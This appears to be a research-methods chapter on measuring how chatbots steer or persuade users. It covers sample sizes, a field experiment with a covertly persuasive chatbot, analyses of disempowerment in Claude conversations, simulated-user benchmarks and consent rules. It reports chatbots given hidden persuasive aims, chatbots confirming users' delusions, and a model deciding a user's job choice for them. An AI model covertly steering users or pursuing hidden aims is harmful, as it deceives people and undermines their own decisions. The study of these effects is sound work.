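A researcher who can choose among several controls and outcomes after seeing the data can nearly always find a result. With 20 unrelated outcomes and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. *Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, the main comparison and the planned analysis before collecting the results. The plan for a steering study should name the control, since Conlon and Schwardmann's data would support quite different conclusions depending on the comparison.

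They also took all 30 decisions from an earlier study, which limited their freedom to choose favourable tasks. When they asked 249 researchers to predict the results, 82% expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart, but the opposite happened. Salvi and colleagues also report that several of their registered predictions were wrong, including the prediction that chatbots would make people more likely to keep their book than a search page would.

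Preregistered studies still depart from their plans. Velez and colleagues list six deviations. For the weekly surveys, for example, they used a larger control group than planned but also reported the original comparison. They had also promised to run one check before exporting any outcome data, but ran it after seeing preliminary results. Because they published the plan, readers can judge how much each change matters.

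### How many participants a study needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a study needs to detect it. If d is the expected difference between two arms in SDs, the number of people in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 SD for one openly persuasive conversation and 0.034 SD for eight weeks of covert persuasion. For effects of those sizes:

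- **0.36 SD:** 15.7 / 0.36² ≈ 121 people per arm
- **0.034 SD:** 15.7 / 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people per arm

An effect about a tenth as large thus needs more than 100 times as many people.

Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce these numbers. If r is the correlation between ratings before and after, the required sample falls from n to n × (1 − r²). With the 0.94 from Frantzi and colleagues' control arm, it falls from 121 people to about 14, and from 13,600 to about 1,600. But that correlation came from two ratings in a single session, and opinions shift more over weeks. With r = 0.7, the larger study would still need about 6,900 people per arm.

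Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and adjusted for six earlier measures of opinion, among other things. The *standard error* of their estimate, which is the half-width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 1.96, was 0.018 SD. Without the adjustment, it could have been as high as 0.04 SD. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD requires a standard error of about 0.012 SD, so even this study had fewer people than the formula requires.

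The choice of control also affects the required sample size. In the invented example, the chatbot moves people 8 points towards buying and the ordinary version moves them 5. If the SD is 20 points, detecting the 8-point difference from no conversation (0.4 SD) takes about 98 people per arm. Detecting the 3-point difference from the ordinary version (0.15 SD) takes about 700 per arm.

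## Field experiments and records of ordinary use

An experiment with the right control and enough participants can still mislead, because the researchers choose the topic and pay people to keep discussing it. Outside the laboratory, a user may never raise that topic, or may leave after one reply.

AI systems can be very persuasive in conversations arranged by researchers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems changed more minds than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where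 is all the AI persuasion?*, wrote in November that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

The two positions are compatible, because the average effect across all users has two parts:

average effect = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

In a laboratory experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the conversation being studied. If a chatbot moves people 8 points in the laboratory but only one user in ten ever has that conversation, the average effect across all users is 0.8 points, provided the conversation works equally well outside the laboratory.

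### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues measured both parts under conditions close to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and file uploads, so people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those invited.

For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three arms:

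| Arm | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view on universal basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Open | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the person's view on basic income |

The chatbot's covert instruction was to mention basic income briefly when a conversation already touched on something related, and otherwise not to mention it. Participants in every arm earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

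In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income before and after the conversation. The first set of answers measures the effect of the eight weeks, because only the covert arm had used the persuasive chatbot by then. The second set, compared with the control arm's answers, measures the effect of the open conversation.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
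|---|---|---|
| Change in views on basic income | 0.034 SD (interval 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Agreement that it felt biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

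The covert effect on views passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but its confidence interval just reaches zero. The weekly surveys during the eight weeks, which had a single question about basic income, showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

Velez and colleagues had expected the chatbot to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the covert arm, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. They then added the news story and topic suggestions to every arm, and by the end the chatbot had mentioned the policy to 60% of the covert arm. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with the new features, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert arm's conversations.

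The researchers had picked this policy partly because it could come up in many conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite an analysis of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of those conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that Americans use Claude for political information, not recommendations.

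### From the effect of assignment to the effect on those reached

The 0.034 SD figure is the *effect of assignment*, also called the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone in the covert arm with everyone in the other two arms, including the four in ten who never heard about basic income.

Comparing the control arm with only the people reached would lose the benefit of random assignment. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot about jobs may have just lost one and be rethinking basic income anyway.

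Dividing the effect of assignment by the share of people reached avoids this problem. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert arm raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because some replies mentioned the policy without arguing that side. If the arguments moved the people they reached by an average of e and had no effect on anyone else, then

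0.51 × e + 0.49 × 0 = 0.034

e = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The confidence interval grows in the same proportion, to between 0 and 0.136. The calculation therefore gives a larger estimate but no stronger evidence that the effect exists. It also depends on two assumptions:

- **Assignment changed views only through these arguments.** Economists call this the *exclusion restriction*. It would fail if neutral mentions of basic income also moved people, or if the instruction changed the tone of other replies about work. The estimate would then be too high. Dividing by the 60% who heard any mention gives 0.057 SD.
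- **Nobody heard such an argument only because they were in another arm.** This is *monotonicity*. It is plausible here, since the unmodified chatbot made such an argument to only about 1% of people.

The result applies to people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to make such a remark, and it may not hold for others. It also does not distinguish someone who heard one passing remark in August from someone who heard five in September.

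### Why the covert effect was so small

One open conversation moved people about 10.6 times as far as assignment to the covert arm did. The chatbot argued its side to only half the people assigned to that arm, which explains a factor of about 2 and leaves a factor of about 5.

The chatbots could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 or 0.82 SD, depending on which of the platform's two models they talked to. But the covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

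The effect of a remark may also fade. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the time of the survey. The effect of assignment was 0.099 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had given it one in the seven days before. The topics people chose determined which group they were in, so something other than fading could explain the difference.

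An earlier test on the same platform gives better evidence of fading. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented social media's effects on mental health favourably to a random half of them and gave the rest both sides. The two groups' views differed by 0.17 SD that week, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when the difference was no longer statistically significant.

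If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.21 SD after three weeks, or six times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first. It would have shown how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

They also tested whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. They applied the covert instruction to each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further.

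This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter. In a similar split, based on a count of earlier openings, 63% of the top third and 39% of the bottom third heard at least one argument. If each person who heard one moved 0.07 SD, the effects in the two groups would differ by only 0.24 × 0.07 ≈ 0.017 SD, which is too little for this study to detect.

### What users noticed

People in the covert arm were slightly more likely than those in the control arm to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The control arm rated the same chatbot without the instruction, so general suspicion of chatbots can't explain the difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the covert arm would give a higher rating than one from the control arm only about 54% of the time. For the open conversation, the figure would be about 86%.

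Covert persuasion was hard to notice, but it also changed people's views very little. Perceived persuasion rose about 3.8 times as much as views changed for the covert chatbot (0.128/0.034), and 4.3 times as much for the open conversation (1.55/0.36). Relative to its effect, the covert persuasion was therefore almost as noticeable as the open persuasion. The covert ratio is very uncertain, because the covert effect could be close to zero.

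Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this would risk losing users. People in the covert arm were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as people in the other arms did and sent about as many messages, so the evidence that a company would lose users comes from what people said they would do.

### How far the result applies

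Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies, and that changing a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to produce persuasion that is both effective and undetected. Some features of their design may have made the covert effect larger than it would be in practice, and others smaller.

Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so their opinions should be fairly easy to change. Paying participants for ten conversations a week probably gave the chatbot more chances to steer them, as did the features the researchers added midway. But people who chat to earn $4 may read the replies less carefully. The researchers also deliberately kept the instruction restrained, while a company could train a model to persuade or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter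 persuasive information.

The result applies least well to steering on a question that the user brings. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise its subject, but the woman deciding about the flat raises the subject herself, so a chatbot that favours buying has a chance to steer everyone who asks. Finance was the topic of 9.4% of the donated ChatGPT conversations that Karnam and colleagues studied, so such questions are not rare. An arranged conversation about a decision she really faces may be the closer model of her case, as long as she would have stayed for as many turns at home.

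An average over all users can also hide an effect on a small group of them. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users ask whether to buy or rent, and its closing questions move each of them 8 points towards buying. The average shift across all users is 0.16 points, which even a very large field experiment would probably miss.

A better field experiment would include only people whose first message is about buying or renting, and randomly assign them to a chatbot with or without the closing questions. The first message comes before any reply, so the chatbot can't influence who enters the study. Some months later, the researchers could ask everyone, including those who left after one turn, what they had decided.

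### Disempowering patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Chatbot companies have records of conversations that no researcher arranged. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic (which makes Claude), the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analyses about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate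 or severe.

Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the chatbot | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

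The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about 1 in 300 conversations. Conversations with higher ratings on these factors mostly had higher rates of disempowerment potential.

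Reality distortion usually came from the chatbot agreeing with what the user already suspected, and outright fabrication was rare. In most of these cases, the distortion grew over the conversation as the user built on each confirmation and asked for another. The other two types were more stable from turn to turn. For example, a user might keep asking the chatbot to write their next message to a partner. Anthropic stresses in its summary that these users asked for verdicts and scripts and were "not being passively manipulated".

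The categories would miss much of the steering in the flat example. Falsely telling the woman that house prices never fall would count as reality distortion, and deciding for her and writing the offer would count as action distortion. But a series of accurate replies, each ending with a mortgage question, might well be rated "none", because she makes every decision herself and believes nothing false.

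#### How reliable the ratings are

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. The model chose the same level in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with four levels, a rater who marked everything "mild" would be within one level unless the right answer was "severe".

Small classification errors matter a lot when cases are rare. Suppose 1 in 245 conversations actually has moderate potential for reality distortion, and the model misclassifies a tenth of these as severe. That adds 1 false severe case per 2,450 conversations, which is more than half the reported rate of 1 in 1,300. Rating severe cases as less serious would leave them out of the count. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they don't account for these errors.

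In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter also discarded about 12% of those that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This would make the reported rates slightly too low. Both checks used conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down, and the models may perform differently on ordinary ones.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, which they call *actualised* disempowerment. In some conversations, users said they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. One cluster of users said things like "it wasn't me". Signs of actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actualised action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers found no cases of actualised value judgement distortion.

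The researchers regard these rates as probable minimums, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. That is reasonable, but false detections could also make the rates too high. The researchers had only a handful of real examples for checking how accurately the model detects these cases. If it wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000 (0.01%), those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018% rate.

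### Why records can't show what the user would otherwise have thought

A transcript contains only what the user typed while using the chatbot, so it has no equivalent of a control arm. Some people whose conversations showed signs of actualised reality distortion told Claude "you've opened my eyes". They may have changed their minds, or they may have held the belief for years and been pleased that Claude agreed. If Claude had disagreed, some might have looked for support elsewhere.

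People in a crisis may ask a chatbot to make more decisions for them and accept more of its answers, but they might rely just as much on a friend or a horoscope. The link between vulnerability and disempowerment potential therefore doesn't show how much the chatbot added, however large the sample. The same model also rated both from the same transcript, so a misreading could affect both ratings and make the link look stronger than it is.

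Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started submitting ratings. The paper doesn't attribute the rise to any one cause. Separating these explanations would require a group that kept using the old model over the same months.

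Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have acted on a false belief, but well below average where they showed signs of regretting a judgement or an action. A company that relied on approval to detect harm would miss the people who never realised they had been misled.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) shows that transcripts alone can give a misleading picture of a chatbot's effect on users. In this experiment, chatbots talked to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. A sizeable minority reflected on their behaviour during the chat, and some said they were willing to change. But there was no detectable difference in later behaviour between the users who had talked to a chatbot and a control group. Whether a user's conversation had been reflective or hostile also did little to predict any change.

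Records are better for showing what happens and how often. For example, they can reveal that people ask chatbots to judge their partners, which a researcher might not have thought to test. *Who's in Charge?* itself calls for interviews with users, analysis of several conversations by the same person, and randomised trials.

A company could run such a trial within ordinary use by changing the chatbot's behaviour for a random half of its users, but outside researchers usually can't. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers must rely either on analyses that often address the company's questions rather than their own, or on public datasets skewed towards casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude records. Velez and colleagues avoided the problem by building their own chatbot, but had to pay people to use it.

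## Tests with simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, and records of ordinary use have no control arm. Simulated tests avoid both problems because they need no human participants. One language model, the *simulator*, plays a user with a persona and a goal. A second is the chatbot under test, and a third often judges the transcript. Gong and colleagues measured their completion rate this way.

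A simulated user, unlike a person, can start the same conversation with any number of chatbots without remembering the earlier ones. However, it doesn't have a mind that a chatbot could influence.

### One run, step by step

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten chatbots in 48,540 simulated conversations. Each conversation tests for one helpful or harmful behaviour. In one example, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to decide, and the test is whether the chatbot invites the learner to weigh the options. A run has five steps:

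1. A language model writes a script with a persona, a reason for asking, and a hidden aim of getting the chatbot to fail. The script also sets *anchors*, which are things the simulated user must do at particular turns. At turn three, for example, the learner stresses that the enrolment deadline is close.
2. The simulator writes a short private plan and then a message. Software removes the plan and makes small changes to the message's capitals, punctuation and spelling.
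3. The chatbot replies, having seen only the messages and any system prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to six turns.
5. The judge reads the transcript and a definition of the behaviour, but not the script, and marks the behaviour as present or absent.

To choose the simulator, five experts rated the realism of six models in ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest. In a later check of 86 conversations, experts rated its realism 3.07 out of 4 on average and judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71% of the conversations, so these users were plausible but unusually insistent.

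Anchors make repeated runs more alike. When the researchers ran the same scripts several times, the scripted objectives the user covered differed between pairs of runs in 6.1% of cases with anchors and 18.9% without. But anchors can hide steering. If the script makes the woman mention renting at turn four, the chatbot can't lead her to forget it, so a steering study should also include runs without anchors.

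The judge gave the same verdict three times in a row for 82.5% of a sample of conversations, and it agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases compared. However, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten chatbots tested, and it came second overall, behind another model from the same family. Using a judge from outside the group would rule out favouritism.

On average, the chatbots showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worse on tests of users' agency and purpose, where the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. In one of these conversations, a simulated user was weighing a secure job against an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer". When challenged, it admitted that it had sounded too certain, so a judge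 who read only this last reply would have missed the failure.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that such failure rates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the scripts are designed to provoke it. The chatbots may also have recognised that they were being tested. In one set of tests on intruding on users' planning, the chatbots failed all 420 conversations that checked for harmful behaviour. The researchers want to check the scoring rules before concluding that every model has this fault.

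### Drift without steering instructions

In *Model vs. User* (2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues staged ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and one of three assistant models. Each conversation opened with a fixed message about a dilemma between two values, such as self-direction and security. In some conversations, the researchers told only the simulated user to push for one of the values. In others, they also steered the assistant towards the same value or the opposite one. In a baseline condition, they steered neither the user nor the assistant.

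They measured which value the assistant expressed, not what the user thought. A *probe*, a formula fitted to texts with value labels, estimated from the model's internal activity how strongly it represented each value. If aₜ and bₜ are the scores for the two values at turn t, in SDs, then

relative alignment: Aₜ = aₜ − bₜ

temporal effect = the average of A₁ to A₁₀

net drift = A₁₀ − A₁

With no steering on either side, Qwen3-14B had a net drift of −0.87 on the dilemmas about self-direction and security. It strongly favoured self-direction at first, but less so as the conversation went on. On a second pair of values, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power, it moved 0.97 towards universalism, while Llama 3.1 70B barely moved (−0.01). A change over several turns therefore doesn't by itself show that an instruction caused it, so simulated tests also need an unsteered arm.

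The average can also hide how quickly steering fades. When Qwen3-14B had a system prompt favouring self-direction and the user pushed for security, A was 2.10 in the first turn and only about 0.1 to 0.4 in the rest. If the last nine turns averaged 0.25, the temporal effect would be

(2.10 + 9 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.44

and almost half of it would come from the first reply.

When the assistant and the user favoured opposing values, the value that the assistants favoured without steering prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. Instructing one chatbot to favour buying and another to favour renting may therefore steer users unequally, as Velez and colleagues found with basic income. Liscio and colleagues had not checked the probe against human judgements, and they say their results are not evidence of how real users would be affected.

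### When the simulated user drifts

The simulator can also lose track of its own goal. In part of *Drift No More?*, three models played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's predictions for the next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the customer's original goal. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

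where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a word y, p(y) is the reference model's probability for it, and Σ means adding up over all possible words. If the only possible words were "buy" and "rent", and the tested model gave them 0.8 and 0.2 while the reference gave each 0.5, D would be

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

Identical predictions give a D of 0.

Divergence levelled off instead of growing with every turn. To estimate the level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

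change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, so it settles at −a/b, where the change is zero. In one set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B had a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, which gives a settling point of about 20.4.

The results suggest that divergence levels off in short conversations, but they are weak evidence of a force pulling the model back towards its goal, which is how the researchers interpret a negative b. Random variation around a fixed average would also give a b of about −1, and the estimates without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43.

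The divergence can also level off while the simulated customers are straying from their goal. A language model judge rated how well they kept to their profile and goal, and the averages were only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5. Reminding the customers of their goal at turns four and seven raised the averages to between 3.3 and 3.4 and cut the divergence by 6 to 12%.

If a simulated version of the woman with the flat stops asking about renting, the simulator may have lost track of her goal without the chatbot steering it. Reminding the simulator of her goal reduces this risk, but real users don't get reminders, so the simulated user could become harder to steer than a real person. Using the same simulator with both chatbots is a better safeguard, but it is incomplete because one chatbot may cause the simulator to lose track of the goal more than the other does.

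### Replaying real messages

In *replay*, a researcher takes real users' opening messages, instead of inventing them, and sends each one to several versions of a chatbot. Since each version gets the same message, the replies can differ only because of the chatbot or random variation, which averages out over repeated runs.

Li and colleagues turned to replay after simulation had partly failed. They first had language models play the participants in their board game study, producing 270 conversations. The coach usually gave away the best move when a simulated player asked for it, as it did with real players. But it became more likely to give the move away when simulated players thought aloud, and less likely when real players did.

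The researchers then went back to the real players' messages. They kept the board and the earlier conversation fixed and rewrote single messages, for example changing "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" They ran both versions through four models acting as coach and counted the replies that gave away the best move:

| Coach | Player suggests a move | Player asks for a move |
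|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 94% |

Each row shows the effect of the player's wording, and each column shows how the coaches differ when the wording is the same. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from 149 messages and the others from 40, so comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the others are less exact.

In the flat example, a researcher could replay a few hundred real opening messages about buying or renting, with and without the instruction to end replies with a question. Counting how many replies discuss the cost of renting would show how the instruction affects the chatbot's replies. It wouldn't show whether people answer the closing questions or change their minds. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, replay predicted who would hear more of the chatbot's arguments but not whose views would change.

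Replay also becomes unreliable after the first reply. If the woman's real second message was "Fixed, I think", it would make no sense after a reply that asked about her rent. One solution is to branch a conversation at a chosen point and compare only the next replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) did this with 518 simulated conversations about mental health. The researchers found the first concerning reply in each, rewrote the user message just before it, and compared the chatbot's replies to the two versions.

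### Simulated and real changes of mind

Suppose a simulated user says after six turns that she now leans towards buying. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements predict what a person would say. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their views on three topics, read three Reddit comments on each, and rated their views again. Six language models then simulated each person, using the person's demographics and personality scores.

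When the models also had the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction. But their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models didn't accurately predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the real starting views, all six failed. This is a particular problem in long simulations, where every starting view after the first comes from the model.

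Models also respond to different features of an argument than people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not. They were wrong about 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these errors may be due to the labels, since a poster may never have read an unsuccessful reply.

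Replies that brought in new content persuaded people more often, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Tests with simulated users might therefore overestimate how persuasive a chatbot is when it repeats the user's framing and underestimate it when it raises something new. Adding more simulators may not help, because the models agreed with one another more than with people.

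#### Predicting belief change from real conversations

The closest test to a steering study is Puppet, a dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot with hidden aims. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a helpful one or none. In some arms, it also knew the person's profile. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

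Four models then read each transcript and the person's first rating, and predicted the second:

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Typical error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points. The best model's error was only about a tenth lower. Adding people's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help.

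The models also had the advantage of reading what the real person had said, which they would not have in a full simulation. These are older models, but Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models did not always simulate people more accurately.

A bias that is the same in both arms cancels out when a researcher compares them. But Llama's predictions were worse when the chatbot had a harmful aim, because they overestimated how far people had moved. A study that relied on these predictions would exaggerate the damage done by harmful steering.

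Looking for manipulative language was even less informative. Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from earlier research to the same conversations. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. A judge may therefore correctly identify manipulation in a transcript without being able to tell whether it changed the person's beliefs.

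### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are most useful for screening chatbots before a study with people. A researcher with 20 possible system prompts can test them all and drop any that don't produce the intended closing questions, or that are meant for the neutral arm but steer users anyway. This only requires the simulated messages to roughly resemble those of real users.

Researchers can use recorded conversations to check whether simulated users reply as real users do. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) gives each simulator a real session with a coding assistant up to a user's reply, has it write that reply, and compares it with what the user wrote. Because errors can build up, it also has the simulator write three replies in a row. For a steering study, the simulator should also follow the chatbot's suggestions about as often as people do. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues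 collected, people followed them about 43% of the time.

Tests with simulated users can also *find failures*. If the chatbot invents a deadline in one simulated conversation, it is capable of doing so, however artificial the user. Finding no failures is weaker evidence. If 300 independent runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3/300, at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test.

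Finally, simulated users can stand in for people in conversations that would be too risky for participants. Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion from their experiment for this reason. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide by having a language model play the user. Its early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the researchers changed the instructions to make the simulated users more realistic, many of them ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Such a test can show that a chatbot fails to offer help, but it can't show how the chatbot's reply would affect a person in crisis, which no ethical experiment could test either.

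## Consent, deception and debriefing

Researchers who test steering on people must decide what to tell them beforehand. If the consent form warns a woman deciding whether to buy a flat that the chatbot may push her towards buying, she will watch for it, which an ordinary user would not do. If the form says only that the study is about how people use chatbots, she agrees without knowing something that might have made her refuse. Warnings can change the results. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people reported bias almost twice as often when the persuasive chatbot came with a warning and labels.

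### What the rules require

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with human participants. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US health department, consent normally includes an explanation of the study's purposes. An institutional review board, the committee that approves such research, may let researchers leave this out on five conditions:

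- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out otherwise.
- If it uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The change does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A review board might decide that a chatbot pressing people to buy flats poses minimal risk, because estate agents do this every day. But people may be less on their guard with a chatbot that seems to have nothing to sell.

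Even with altered consent, researchers must give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, which might well include the fact that the chatbot has a hidden aim. Researchers can partly resolve this problem by telling participants that they will not explain the study's full purpose until the end. A board can also waive consent under the same five conditions. Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) notes that researchers mainly request waivers for studies that use existing data or involve deception.

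A deception study can be exempt from most of the Common Rule only if the participants are adults and the procedure is brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect. Participants must also be told in advance that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purposes, or misled about them, and must agree to take part. A ten-minute chat about an imaginary flat could qualify, but a study that steers people towards a real mortgage probably could not.

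The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) permits deception only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It prohibits deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception to participants as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let them withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct participants' misconceptions.

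The association's 1982 wording, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces, adds that researchers who delay or withhold the explanation have a special responsibility to make sure participants are not harmed. The association was still revising its code in August 2026, according to its conference programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*.

Letting people withdraw their data can bias a steering study in the same way as unequal dropout, because those who feel most misled may be the most likely to withdraw. Researchers should therefore report how many people in each arm withdrew their data.

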